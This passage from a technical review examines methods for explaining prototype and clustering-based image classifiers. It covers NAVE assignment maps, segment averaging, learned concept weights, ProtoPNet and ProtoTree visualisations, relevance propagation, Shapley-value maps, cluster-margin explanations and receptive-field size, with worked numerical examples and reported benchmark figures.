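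Boubekki and Clemmensen leave the network alone and take the detail from its earlier layers, where the grid is still fine. They use a method that Boubekki, Fadel and Mair call NAVE, short for Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations. A ResNet-34 has four blocks of layers. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the second block produces a 28×28 grid with 128 numbers per cell, the third a 14×14 grid with 256, and the fourth the familiar 7×7 grid with 512. The version called B234 combines all three:

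1. The program enlarges the two coarser grids to 28×28 by linear interpolation, which fills in new cells with weighted averages of their neighbors.
2. In each grid, it scales the vector at every cell to unit length and then divides it by the number of entries, 128, 256 or 512.
3. It joins the three vectors at each cell into one vector of 896 numbers.
4. It runs k-means on the joined vectors of each class's training pictures, and labels each cell of a new picture with the nearest centroid.

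The assignment map now has 784 cells instead of 49, each covering 8 by 8 pixels. The joined vector combines fine detail from the second block, such as edges and texture, with more abstract features from the fourth. In the woodpecker photograph that Boubekki, Fadel and Mair use, the scene is easier to recognize with three blocks than with two.

The second step determines which block has the most influence on the labels. Scaling to unit length already balances blocks of different sizes, since a unit vector has length 1 however many entries it has. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair also divide by the number of entries for the same purpose, which leaves vectors of length 1/128, 1/256 and 1/512. K-means uses squared distances, so differences in the three blocks count in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. The fourth block, the only one that the linear classifier uses, gets 1/21 of the weight, or about 5%.

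An ablation of the random forest experiment by Boubekki, Fadel and Mair suggests that dividing by the number of entries may make the labels less informative about the class. With labels from the last three blocks of a ResNet-50, the forest reached 86.2% on STL-10 when both scaling to unit length and dividing were used, and 90.2% with scaling alone. On digits, the figures were 98.7% and 99.3%. However, dividing slightly improved the overlap between segments and objects, so it may give tidier regions.

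### Carrying the scores to the finer grid

The finer assignment map has no scores of its own. The linear classifier has weights for the 512 numbers of the fourth block and none for the other two, so there is no dot product to take on the 28×28 grid. Boubekki and Clemmensen carry the scores over from the coarse grid instead, one block at a time:

1. Start with the att values on the 7×7 grid.
2. Compute an assignment map on the 14×14 grid from the third and fourth blocks.
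3. Enlarge the att map to 14×14, and replace each value with the average over its segment in the new assignment map.
4. Repeat both steps on the 28×28 grid, with labels from all three blocks.

The procedure needs no gradients or extra runs of the network. But it assumes that a coarse cell and the finer cells under it describe the same part of the image, which is only roughly true when a feature vector can also depend on distant pixels.

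Averaging within segments preserves the map's total exactly. Enlarging the grid adds cells, so the mean is the quantity to compare, and it may change. Take a row of three cells with values 0, 6 and 0, whose mean is 2. One common way to double the number of cells is to line up the centers of the outermost cells, which gives 0, 2.4, 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 and 0, with a mean of 2.4. Another is to line up the outer edges, which gives 0, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 0 and keeps the mean at 2. Boubekki and Clemmensen don't specify which method they use. A program can preserve the mean by copying each value into all the smaller cells that replace the original one, or by rescaling the finished map to match the original mean.

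A more serious limit is that all the map's information about the classifier still comes from 49 scores, one for each cell of the 7×7 grid. The sharp outline of a wing in the finished map comes from clustering features in earlier blocks. The network's features differ on the two sides of the outline, but this doesn't show that the classifier treats the two sides differently, because no score covers anything smaller than a cell. If a cell with a score of 6 covers part of a red crown and part of the sky, the clustering determines how much of the 6 each gets, without using the class weights. If the sky elsewhere scores close to zero, averaging will lower the sky's share, which is probably right in most pictures but wrong when the classifier does use that one patch of sky.

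*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) states the assumption behind this kind of averaging, that points in the same region should have the same value. The method adds up the positive gradients of the class score in each of several layers, combines the layers into one map, and averages it over k-means segments from those layers in turn. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, the overlap between map and object was 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for class activation maps.

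Cai and Abhayaratne want maps that cover whole objects, to serve as training data for segmentation networks. They note that ordinary class activation maps fall short of this because they mark only the most distinctive parts of an object and sometimes the background. An explanation may need to show exactly those areas, because a classifier may well recognize a woodpecker by its crown and the tree trunk. Averaging over the whole bird would then increase the map's overlap with the bird but make the map less faithful to the classifier. Boubekki and Clemmensen apply the same averaging to explanations, but their experiments measure how well prototypes align with the data and how accurately the labels predict the class, not whether the averaged map still reflects the classifier.

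### The price of three blocks

The finer labels match the classes less closely, and the accuracy of the vote count measures this loss. With labels from three blocks, the accuracy falls on all three datasets.

| Test accuracy | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| B4, last block only | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| B234, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

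Boubekki and Clemmensen describe this as a slight reduction in performance, which is fair for digits. On birds, however, B234 is 26.3 points below the network and 22.4 points below B4. B234 also misclassifies 14.5% of the bird photographs in the training set, while B4 misclassifies none. Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute the drop to the earlier blocks, whose features make the class signal less distinct.

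The random forest results support this only in part. On birds, adding one earlier block raised the forest's accuracy from 61.6% to 66.0%, but adding a second lowered it to 54.6%. Another possible cause of B234's losses is the fourth block's small weight in the clustering, as the ablation on STL-10 also suggests. Running B234 on the birds without dividing by the number of entries would show how much of the drop comes from the earlier features.

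The importance map's values come from the linear classifier, which still gets 79.1% right, so the drop does not in itself make that map less accurate. It does affect how readers can use the two maps together, because with B234 the labels and the network differ by 26.3 points in accuracy and must therefore point to different species in at least 26.3% of the test photographs. If the labels distinguish species poorly, some segments also probably combine positions that the linear classifier scores very differently, and averaging erases those differences.

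### A fixed weight for each label

Segment averages are computed separately for each image, so the same label can be important in one image and not in another. A simpler scheme would give each label one weight per class and use it for all images. The obvious choice for this weight is the dot product of the label's prototype with the class weights.

This choice follows from the framework in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), which uses concepts to approximately reconstruct the feature vectors. K-means is the strictest case, in which a single prototype represents each vector. If pₖ replaces every feature vector with label k, the class score becomes an average of the terms pₖ · c, and removing label k changes the score by exactly the amount its terms contribute.

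Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that when concepts come from the layer just before a linear classifier, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank them in the best possible order for tests that remove or add concepts one by one. This is because the score is a sum over concepts, with no interactions that the methods could treat differently. The choice among these methods therefore matters much less at this layer than it does for pixels.

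However, the guarantee applies only to the reconstructed features, and k-means reconstructs features poorly. For a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, the relative error was 0.66 with k-means, compared with 0.54 for principal component analysis, which describes the data by its main directions of variation. In the four-position example, the prototypes give label A a weight of 1 for class A and label B a weight of 0. The reconstructed score for A is 0.25 instead of 1.75, and B wins with 0.75. These scores match the vote count because a prototype has replaced the long feature vector at position 1. Segment averages use the picture's own feature vectors and keep the correct total, which is a good reason to prefer them for explaining a single prediction.

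K-means produced the most stable prototypes when Fel, Boutin and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures. Its instability score was 0.08, compared with 0.38 for principal components.

### Weights learned from data

Li and colleagues also average an importance map over each label's positions, using Grad-CAM, and then estimate how each label relates to each class during training. They save the network at intervals and recompute the averages for each saved version. They group the pictures whose class probabilities changed in similar ways between two saved versions. They then fit a ridge regression (a linear fit that favors small coefficients) to predict the changes in probability from the changes in label importance. This gives each label a coefficient for each class at each stage.

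For handwritten digits, one label for a corner at the center right helped separate 7s from 2s early in training. When Li and colleagues retrained the network with the data in a different order, it separated the two digits by other patterns, starting with a dot near the top. The weights therefore describe how the network separated the digits in one training run, not what distinguishes a 7 from a 2 in general.

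The coefficients are correlations, although Li and colleagues describe the labels as driving the predictions. Their regression also keeps only increases in a label's importance above a threshold, so decreases can't account for anything. In the retrained network, one label seemed to support sometimes 2 and sometimes 7, so as a test they continued training on digits without that label. After one pass through the data, confusions between 2 and 7 averaged 9.8, compared with 14.8 when they used all the digits. On CIFAR-10, a similar procedure for cats and dogs reduced confusions from 261 to 239, with standard deviations of 31 and 22 over five runs. These results are encouraging but weak evidence for the weights, because Li and colleagues did not compare them with removing the same number of pictures at random.

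*Prospector Heads* (Machiraju, Derry and colleagues, 2024) drops the classifier and learns the weights from the images' class labels. Its image experiments use Camelyon16, a set of very large microscope images of tissue, some of which contain cancer that has spread. The method cuts each image into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, computes a feature vector for each patch with a frozen network, and uses k-means to assign each vector one of a small number of labels, such as 15. It then counts how often each label occurs in an image and how often each pair of labels occurs in the same neighborhood.

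Each label and each pair gets one weight. One version takes the weights from a logistic regression that predicts whether the image contains cancer. The other, which worked better in almost every setting, compares average frequencies:

weight = log₂(average frequency in cancer images) − log₂(average frequency in healthy images).

If a label makes up 8% of cancer images and 2% of healthy ones, its weight is log₂(8/2) = 2. A statistical test then removes weights that could be due to chance. A patch's score is the sum of the weights of all labels and pairs in its neighborhood. With K labels there are at most 2K + K(K − 1)/2 weights, or 135 for 15 labels, so the method can learn from few images (218 in this case).

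Including the neighborhood makes these maps more flexible than segment averages, because two patches with the same label can get different scores if only one lies beside a suspicious pattern. It also blurs the map somewhat, because the weights of neighboring patches affect a harmless patch's score.

On 123 test images, the best version of the method scored 26.3 points higher than the best competing map in average area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a map ranks cancerous patches above healthy ones. The competing maps showed a network's attention or its predictions for single patches. The weights come only from labels for whole images, but Machiraju and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods by comparing maps with outlined tumors in the training images. The method would probably do less well without such outlines.

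More importantly, the result is about where the cancer is, not why a classifier detected it. Machiraju and colleagues state that their method is not designed to explain a model's reasoning. Suppose a classifier recognizes cancer images by a colored stain at the edge of the slide. A faithful map should mark the stain. A prospector map might mark the tumor, the stain or both, depending on how often each appears in cancer images. Replacing the classifier would not change the map. The same is true of maps made with any label weights that come from data alone, including the plain vote.

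### Several patterns at one position

All these schemes give each position only one label. A cell that covers the edge of a wing may be part feather and part sky, but k-means assigns it to just one of the two. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead uses non-negative matrix factorization, which writes a feature vector as a sum of patterns with coefficients of zero or more. The cell at the edge of the wing could then be 0.7 feather and 0.3 sky.

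Such mixtures describe features more compactly. In the comparison by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, the factorization had a reconstruction error of 0.57 on the ResNet-50, much closer to principal components than to k-means. Its patterns were somewhat less stable (0.14). An earlier study of the same idea, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), found that people could interpret patterns from factorization or clustering better than principal components, but that clustering may need more patterns to represent the features equally well.

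CRAFT finds its patterns in crops of pictures that the network assigns to one class. To weight the patterns, it multiplies their coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each pattern, alone or in combination with others. Unlike a segment average, this measure has no sign, so a pattern that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

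NAVE uses earlier layers to draw finer boundaries around its segments. CRAFT uses them to split a pattern that is hard to interpret into narrower ones. It takes the 10% of crops in which the pattern is strongest and factorizes their features from an earlier layer. To locate a pattern in a picture, CRAFT traces the pattern's coefficient back to the pixels with a gradient or perturbation method, so its maps share that method's weaknesses.

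Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new pictures. A score of 1 means people did no better than those who saw no explanations. For a network with a hidden bias in telling huskies from wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, Grad-CAM scored 1.34, and ACE, an older method that runs k-means on the features of cut-out image segments, scored 1.15. CRAFT scored 1.38 without its location maps, so the maps helped. CRAFT's lead over Grad-CAM was much smaller for photographs of leaves, at 1.15 to 1.10. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people predicted the network's answers less well with its explanations than without any.

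## How is a match with one prototype traced back to pixels?

Segment averages and label weights put scores on the cells of a grid, but the feature vector in a cell can depend on pixels far outside it. To mark the pixels behind a match, a program must either assume that they lie in the matching cell, as ProtoPNet does, or trace the match back through the backbone. Researchers have since proposed several ways to trace it. A separate method, designed for clusterings such as k-means, explains why a position got one label and not another. That explanation can differ from the explanation of a match with one prototype.

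### How ProtoPNet scores a match

ProtoPNet adds two small layers to an ordinary backbone, and Chen and colleagues give it ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. The network scores a class in four steps:

1. It computes the squared distance d from every prototype to the feature vector at every position.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)). A small constant ε, such as 0.0001, keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero.
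3. It keeps each prototype's highest similarity over the 49 positions.
4. It multiplies these 2,000 maxima by the class's weights and adds up the products.

The logarithm makes the similarity rise steeply near a perfect match. With ε = 0.0001, reducing the squared distance from 2 to 1 adds only 0.3 to the similarity, while reducing it from 0.01 to 0 adds 4.6. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species and 4.392 to a wing prototype. If ε has this value, the squared distances are about 0.001 and 0.012, so a difference of only about 0.011 changes the similarity by about two points.

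Training makes such close matches possible. One part of the training objective draws at least one position in each picture close to a prototype of the picture's class, and another keeps positions away from the prototypes of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training picture of the same class, so that a real patch can illustrate it.

### From a similarity map to a box

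ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map by interpolation, then marks the match with the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the values. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 5% covers about 2,500 pixels, the area of about two and a half of the 32-pixel tiles.

The 5% threshold is relative to each map, so every prototype gets a box, even one that matches nothing in the image. Only the similarity score shows how good the match was. The box can also cover far more than 5% of the image if the highest values lie in two separate places.

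*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes ProtoTree, a network that arranges its prototypes in a binary decision tree. At each branching point, the program finds the position nearest to that point's prototype and computes e⁻ᵈⁱˢᵗᵃⁿᶜᵉ, which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 for a poor one. It uses this number as the probability of going right and the remainder as the probability of going left. Every path ends in a leaf with learned probabilities for all the classes. The prediction is the average of the leaves' class probabilities, with each leaf weighted by the product of the probabilities along its path.

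After pruning, a tree for the 200 bird species has about 200 prototypes, and explaining one prediction takes about eight decisions. A prototype's effect depends on its place in the tree. If a picture goes right at the first branching point with a probability of 0.1, a prototype farther along that branch can change at most a tenth of the prediction. A poor match can also count as evidence, since it sends the picture left.

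ProtoTree sets every position except the best one to zero before enlarging the map (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*). This is closer to the calculation than ProtoPNet's picture, because positions that don't affect the result no longer appear. But the picture now always marks a single spot around one tile, so it is badly wrong if the important pixels lie elsewhere.

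### Similarity maps and assignment maps

The relation between these maps and an assignment map is easiest to see in a table of similarities with 49 rows, one per position, and 2,000 columns, one per prototype. A similarity map is one column of this table. ProtoPNet keeps the highest value in each column, while nearest-prototype assignment finds the highest value in each row. (Similarity always falls as distance grows, so the most similar prototype is also the nearest.)

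The two maps can disagree. Suppose, for example, that feature vectors have two entries, the first for redness and the second for feather texture. The prototype for a red crown is (4, 3) and the one for a wing is (0, 3).

| Position | Feature vector | Squared distance to crown | Squared distance to wing | Similarity to crown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 3) | 6.25 | 2.25 | 0.15 | wing |
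| 2 | (4, 7) | 16 | 32 | 0.06 | crown |

If these are the only positions, ProtoPNet marks position 1 for the crown prototype, because position 1 is more similar to that prototype than position 2 is. The assignment map labels position 1 as wing and position 2 as crown. Both maps are correct. The assignment map labels position 2 as crown only because position 2 is even farther from the wing prototype.

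The two maps also respond differently when the set of prototypes changes. Adding a prototype for red berries would not change the crown's similarity map, but it could change some labels in the assignment map from "crown" to "red berries". An assignment depends on all the prototypes, so an explanation of it has to include the alternatives.

### Why enlarging the map can mislead

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree assume that a match at the upper left of the grid comes from pixels at the upper left of the picture. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove with a counterexample that a convolutional network's design doesn't guarantee this. Their network has two layers, each with a 3×3 window whose weights are 1 in the upper left corner and 0 elsewhere. They apply it to a 3×3 pixel picture in which only the upper left pixel is 1.

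The first layer moves the 1 to the center of the grid. The second moves it again while shrinking the grid to 2×2, so it ends up at the lower right. Enlarging this grid to the size of the picture marks the lower right, although the only pixel that had any effect is in the upper left corner.

A trained network is unlikely to shift everything in one direction like this, and a pixel's influence usually fades with distance from the center of the receptive field, so the tile is a reasonable first guess. But the proof shows that it is only a guess, because whether it holds for a particular match depends on the learned weights, which the enlarging step doesn't use.

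Even if the tile is in the right place, it may be too coarse. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, trained ProtoPNet on a collection of everyday photographs in which 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, the enlarged map marked the lower left corner of the picture, which contained both grass and the watermark, so the map couldn't show which of them the network had matched.

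In a second experiment, they put a yellow square on every stop sign in a set of training pictures. The trained network recognized all the test stop signs with a square but only 6.5% of those without one, so it relied on the square. But in the enlarged maps, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to cover part of it. Removing those two prototypes cut the accuracy on signs with a square to 21.6%, but retraining the last layer brought it back up to 88.8%. Accuracy on signs without a square stayed at 38.2%, so the network hadn't just learned to answer "stop sign" more often. The other eight prototypes must have carried information about the square, even though their maps didn't show it.

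### Prototypical relevance propagation

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues' alternative is prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which carries one prototype's similarity score back to the pixels in three steps:

1. The position with the highest similarity receives the whole score, and the other positions receive nothing.
2. At that position, the program divides the score among the entries of the feature vector. Each entry's share is proportional to 1/(squared difference from the prototype's entry + ε).
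3. Existing rules for relevance propagation carry these shares back through the backbone to the pixels. In the convolutional layers, they count only positive contributions.

The second step is the new one, because the usual rules cover weighted sums and don't apply directly to distances. It gives larger shares of the score to the entries that agree best with the prototype. For example, suppose a position in another picture has the feature vector (3, 3) and is compared with the crown prototype (4, 3). The squared differences are 1 for redness and 0 for texture, so redness and texture get shares in the ratio 1 to 10,000, and texture receives 99.99% of the score.

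Under this rule, an entry that is close to zero in both vectors counts as near-perfect agreement, so much of the relevance can start from a feature that neither picture contains. The rule also does not account for whether other prototypes agree equally well on a feature. Texture gets nearly all the relevance for the match with the crown, even though the wing prototype has exactly the same texture.

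PRP's maps are much sharper than the enlarged ones. For the horse prototype, the map concentrated on parts of the watermark's text rather than the grass. When Gautam and colleagues put the yellow square on half of the training stop signs, the PRP maps for a test picture marked the square for all ten prototypes, seven of them strongly. This fits the result of the retraining experiment, which didn't use PRP. But Gautam and colleagues also report that two of the other three prototypes had learned no significant feature and reacted strongly to random noise, so a mark on the square isn't enough to show that a prototype represents it.

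### Gradients of a similarity score

Any gradient method that works on a class score can also work on a similarity score. Xu-Darme and colleagues use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several copies of the picture with random noise added. They compute the gradient of the similarity at the position where the prototype matched best, average it over ten noisy copies, and multiply the result by the pixel values. They then average over the three colors, take absolute values, blur the map slightly and keep the top 2% of pixels. These roughly 1,000 pixels cover about the area of one tile, but they can lie anywhere in the picture. Because of the absolute values, they can include pixels that made the match worse.

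The noise is especially important when the picture is the one that supplied the prototype. The feature vector and the prototype are then identical, so the distance is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and a map made from the plain gradient would be blank. Noise moves the feature vector away from the prototype, which gives nonzero gradients, although some may cancel out in the average.

For the same reason, gradients and PRP can give opposite results. At the position with the feature vector (3, 3), texture already matches the crown prototype exactly, so a tiny change in texture has almost no effect on the similarity, while a slight increase in redness would bring the vector closer to the prototype. Multiplying the gradient by the feature values therefore assigns all the importance to redness, because changing it would improve the match. PRP's rule assigns nearly all of it to texture, where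 the match is already good.

Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier results that, for networks with a common type of unit, gradient times input is equivalent to integrated gradients and one version of relevance propagation. These results can't apply to the distance calculation. Integrated gradients measured from (0, 0) would attribute part of the match to texture, because raising texture from 0 to 3 removed 9 units of squared distance. The choice of method therefore still matters for similarity scores, even if it makes little difference inside the backbone.

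PRP and SmoothGrad both did better than enlarging in deletion tests, but the methods give different results for which parts of an image the networks use. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how often less than 5% of the top 2% of pixels fell on the bird. The figures below are for patches in test pictures.

| Network | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad times input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
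| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |

Half of ProtoTree's matches are with the background according to its own pictures, but almost none are according to PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the enlarged maps create a false impression of bias. The deletion tests suggest this is probably right for many of the patches. But a map that marks the bird isn't necessarily more faithful, and the two tracing methods differ by 14 percentage points on the same network. At least one of them must be wrong about many matches, so the true share of background matches in ProtoTree remains uncertain. The differences for ProtoPNet are smaller, partly because it used photographs cropped to the bird, where even a badly placed mark is likely to fall on the bird.

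### Shapley values for a distance

Wolf and colleagues approach the problem from a list of properties that a faithful explanation should have. They argue that ProtoPNet's maps lack several of them:

- The values in a map should add up to the change in output that they explain. An enlarged map shows values from all 49 positions, but the score comes from only one.
- Pixels with no effect should get a value of zero. Enlarging gives high values to whatever lies under the best position.
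- Pixels that do have an effect shouldn't get zero. Cutting the map off at the top 5% removes some of them.

Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm because it makes the class score a nonlinear function of the distances. This objection is weaker, because the class score is still a weighted sum of the similarities, so the logarithm does no harm to a map that explains similarities. They nonetheless drop the logarithm and train networks that base their class scores directly on the distances.

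Their method, ProtoPFaith, then estimates each pixel's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the distance between the picture and a prototype over all orders of adding pixels. These values add up to the total change in distance. The calculation is simple for feature entries, because a squared distance is a sum with one term per entry. If the feature vector moves from (0, 0) to (3, 3), its squared distance to the crown prototype falls from 25 to 1. Redness accounts for 15 of the 24 units and texture for 9. This third answer for the same match depends on the choice of (0, 0) as the starting point.

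Exact Shapley values are impossible to calculate for pixels, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation called DASP. It replaces the numbers inside the network with bell-shaped distributions, each described by a mean and a variance, so that one pass through the network can represent all the random sets of pixels of a given size. DASP assumes that the entries of a feature vector are independent. They aren't, so the published maps only approximately satisfy the properties of exact Shapley values.

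PRP also fixes the best-matching position at the start, while ProtoPFaith explains the smallest distance anywhere in the picture, so a different position can become the best match when pixels are removed. If a photograph shows two red crowns that match the prototype equally well, PRP gives all the credit to one of them, while exact Shapley values would divide it between the two.

Wolf and colleagues tested the maps on the training pictures that supplied the prototypes, where the distance to the prototype starts at zero. They removed the most important pixels step by step and recorded how far the distance rose. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, it rose about 1,000 to 8,000 times as much with ProtoPFaith's maps as with ProtoPNet's.

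These ratios are strong evidence that the enlarged maps don't highlight the pixels that matter most to the distance, but they don't measure how much better ProtoPFaith is as an explanation. ProtoPFaith's Shapley values average the effects of removing pixels, so the test closely resembles the method. ProtoPFaith can also pick out scattered single pixels, whereas an enlarged map always picks a smooth patch. Removing scattered pixels leaves a speckled picture unlike anything in the training set, which may disturb the features more than removing a patch does.

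Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's boxes. For birds, the maps cover the head, the body and large parts of the background, and they infer from this that a prototype summarizes most of the picture. If they are right, the box around a woodpecker's head is easy to understand mainly because it leaves out most of what produced the match.

### Why one label and not another

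PRP, SmoothGrad and ProtoPFaith all explain why a position is close to one prototype. A k-means label, however, only requires the position to be closer to that prototype than to any other. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) show in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* that this comparison has a simple form.

Let h be the feature vector, p_c the prototype that supplies the label and pₖ a competitor. Prototype c wins if the squared distance to k is larger than the squared distance to c. Both distances contain the term ‖h‖², which cancels in the subtraction:

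‖h − pₖ‖² − ‖h − p_c‖² = 2(p_c − pₖ) · h + ‖pₖ‖² − ‖p_c‖².

The last two terms are constants, so the margin between the two prototypes is linear in the feature vector, and p_c − pₖ plays the same role as class weights in a linear classifier. The position gets label c if the margin is positive for every competing prototype, and the margin is smallest for the runner-up.

To divide the margin among the entries of the feature vector h, the program must also divide the margin's constant term among them. Kauffmann and colleagues do this by measuring each entry from the midpoint between the two prototypes, m = (p_c + pₖ)/2, where the margin is zero. The margin then equals 2(p_c − pₖ) · (h − m), a sum with one term per entry and no separate constant. They prove that with only two prototypes, these terms are the Shapley values for a starting point at m.

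For the feature vector (3, 3), the squared distance is 1 to the crown prototype and 9 to the wing prototype, so the margin is 8. The midpoint between the prototypes is (2, 3). Redness contributes 2 × 4 × (3 − 2) = 8 to the margin. Texture contributes 2 × 0 × (3 − 3) = 0 because the two prototypes have the same texture.

Suppose a program removes the feather texture from the picture, changing the vector to (3, 0). The squared distance to the crown rises from 1 to 10, and ProtoPNet's similarity falls from 0.69 to 0.10. The squared distance to the wing rises by the same amount, from 9 to 18, so the margin is still 8 and the label is still "crown". A faithful map for "close to the crown prototype" should therefore mark the pixels that show feathers, while a faithful map for "closer to the crown than to the wing" should mark only the red ones.

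Changing the competitor changes the explanation again. Against a prototype for red brick at (4, 0), redness contributes nothing and texture contributes the whole margin of 9. The wing is narrowly the runner-up, with a margin of 8. If the program considered only the runner-up, a small change in the picture could switch the explanation from the red pixels to the feathers while the label stayed the same.

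Kauffmann and colleagues avoid such jumps by giving every competitor a share of the smallest margin. A competitor with margin M gets a share proportional to e⁻ᵝᴹ, where β is 1 divided by the average of the smallest margin over the data. If that average is 8, the wing gets 53% and the brick 47%. Redness then receives 4.25 of the margin of 8, and texture receives 3.75.

### From the label to the pixels

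Relevance propagation carries these amounts back through the backbone. In the first version of the paper, Kauffmann and colleagues show the result on handwritten digits, with one cluster for each digit. For a 3, the maps mark two empty areas at the left edge. Filling them in would turn the 3 into an 8, so the empty space is part of the reason for the label. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value can't mark these areas if empty pixels have a value of zero.

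A separate map can also be drawn for each competitor. For an image of a 0, the map comparing it with 1 shows a vertical bar, while the map comparing it with 3 shows a stroke at the top. A single heat map for "0" would mix these reasons.

In another demonstration, Kauffmann and colleagues come close to tracing an assignment map back to pixels. They pass one picture through VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and scale the feature vectors at all positions to unit length. They group these vectors into eight clusters and make one pixel map for each cluster. In a painting of dogs playing poker, clusters from the middle of the network correspond to fur, green background and edges in various directions, while those from the last block correspond to objects such as the lamp and the dogs.

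The map for the dog cluster marks a dog's most distinctive parts and mostly omits the fur, although fur identifies dogs in the earlier block. An assignment map would color every position labeled dog, so a reader might assume that the fur contributed to the label.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested the method on STL-10 photographs, with clusters from the last block of VGG-16. They started with empty features, added them in order of claimed importance and recorded how soon the correct cluster appeared. The maximum score is 100, and higher is better. With ten clusters, the method scored 77.9, compared with 75.3 for the best simpler method, which removes one feature at a time. The gap widened with 100 clusters, where the method scored 65.1 and squaring each feature scored 53.3. It narrowed with 1,000 clusters, where the scores were 52.4 and 50.4.

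For a version of the network trained without class labels, the method did worse than squaring at 1,000 clusters (23.4 against 32.5). Kauffmann and colleagues say that a different setting in the propagation rules restores its lead. The standard settings may therefore also work poorly on the bird photographs, where Boubekki and Clemmensen use 2,000 prototypes. The test ranked 256 feature channels from an earlier block, not pixels, so it doesn't measure how accurate the pixel maps are.

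Applying the method to the bird photographs would require further choices, including a rule for passing relevance through the step that scales feature vectors. Boubekki and Clemmensen scale each vector to unit length, which depends on every entry. The margin is therefore linear in the scaled vector but not in the original one.

The second choice is which competitor to compare with the winning prototype. With ten prototypes per species, the runner-up to a woodpecker prototype may be another woodpecker prototype. The explanation would then show why the position matched one and not the other, although either match would count as a vote for woodpecker. To explain the vote, the program should compare the winning prototype with the nearest prototype of a different species. This comparison uses the same formula but may mark quite different pixels.

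## Does a marked region depend only on the pixels it covers?

Enlarging a 7×7 grid to the size of a photograph assumes that each position describes the 32-pixel tile beneath it. Vote maps, segment averages and ProtoPNet's boxes all rely on this assumption, and researchers still make it. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which splits up PIP-Net prototypes that mix several concepts, treats each position as a small region of the picture. In OPAL, Carretero and colleagues call the patch at a prototype's strongest position the "exact evidence" for its contribution. Several experiments have tested the assumption by changing or removing only the pixels outside a region.

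### How far one position reaches

*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives a position's full, or theoretical, receptive field as 899 pixels wide for ResNet-34 and 427 pixels wide for a common version of ResNet-50. Boubekki and Clemmensen's bird experiments use ResNet-34. Although ResNet-34 is shallower, its field is wider because it has twice as many layers with a 3×3 window. At 899 pixels, even a corner position's field covers the whole photograph.

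The fields are also slightly off center relative to the tiles. With the padding that *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists for ResNet-50, the first three fields are centered 2, 34 and 66 pixels from the left edge of the picture, while the first three tiles are centered at 16, 48 and 80. An enlarged map therefore marks a spot about 14 pixels too far to the right and too low, unless training has shifted the most influential pixels in the same direction.

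Kim and colleagues measured the effective receptive field, the part of the picture that noticeably influences a feature vector. They averaged the entries of the central feature vector and computed how strongly this average responds to a small change in each pixel. They set negative responses to zero, averaged the results over the bird collection's test pictures, and fitted a bell curve. Its standard deviation was about 97 pixels for ResNet-34 and 63 for ResNet-50. If influence followed these curves exactly, the central tile would account for about 3% of the total influence in ResNet-34 and 5% in ResNet-50. The tile makes up 2% of the picture, so in ResNet-34 its pixels would have only about one and a half times the average influence.

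These figures may overstate the spread in any one picture. The curve fits ResNet-34 only loosely, and averaging over many pictures smooths out the differences between them. Kim and colleagues point out that the responses for a single picture are sparse. A position may well depend on a few compact areas, but those areas don't have to lie under its tile.

Measurements on larger pictures also show a wide spread. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), a central square 103 pixels wide, about the area of ten tiles, accounted for 20% of the contributions to a ResNet-101 position, and a square about 490 pixels wide accounted for over 99%. The larger square is more than twice as wide as the bird photographs, although the paper's description of this field as limited is fair for its pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

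Training can widen the effective field. When Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes, its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150, out of a theoretical 505. Networks apparently learn to use context, which helps them classify but makes enlarged maps less reliable.

### Vision transformers

Each attention layer in a vision transformer updates every patch's feature vector with information from all the other patches, so after a single layer each vector can depend on the whole image. The architecture does not inherently weaken the influence of distant patches.

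In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about one part of an object ends up in the features of another. They divided birds and faces into parts, averaged the feature vectors within each part, and trained linear classifiers on these averages to predict attributes such as bill shape or wing color. If features were local, those from the head would predict bill shape much better than those from the wing.

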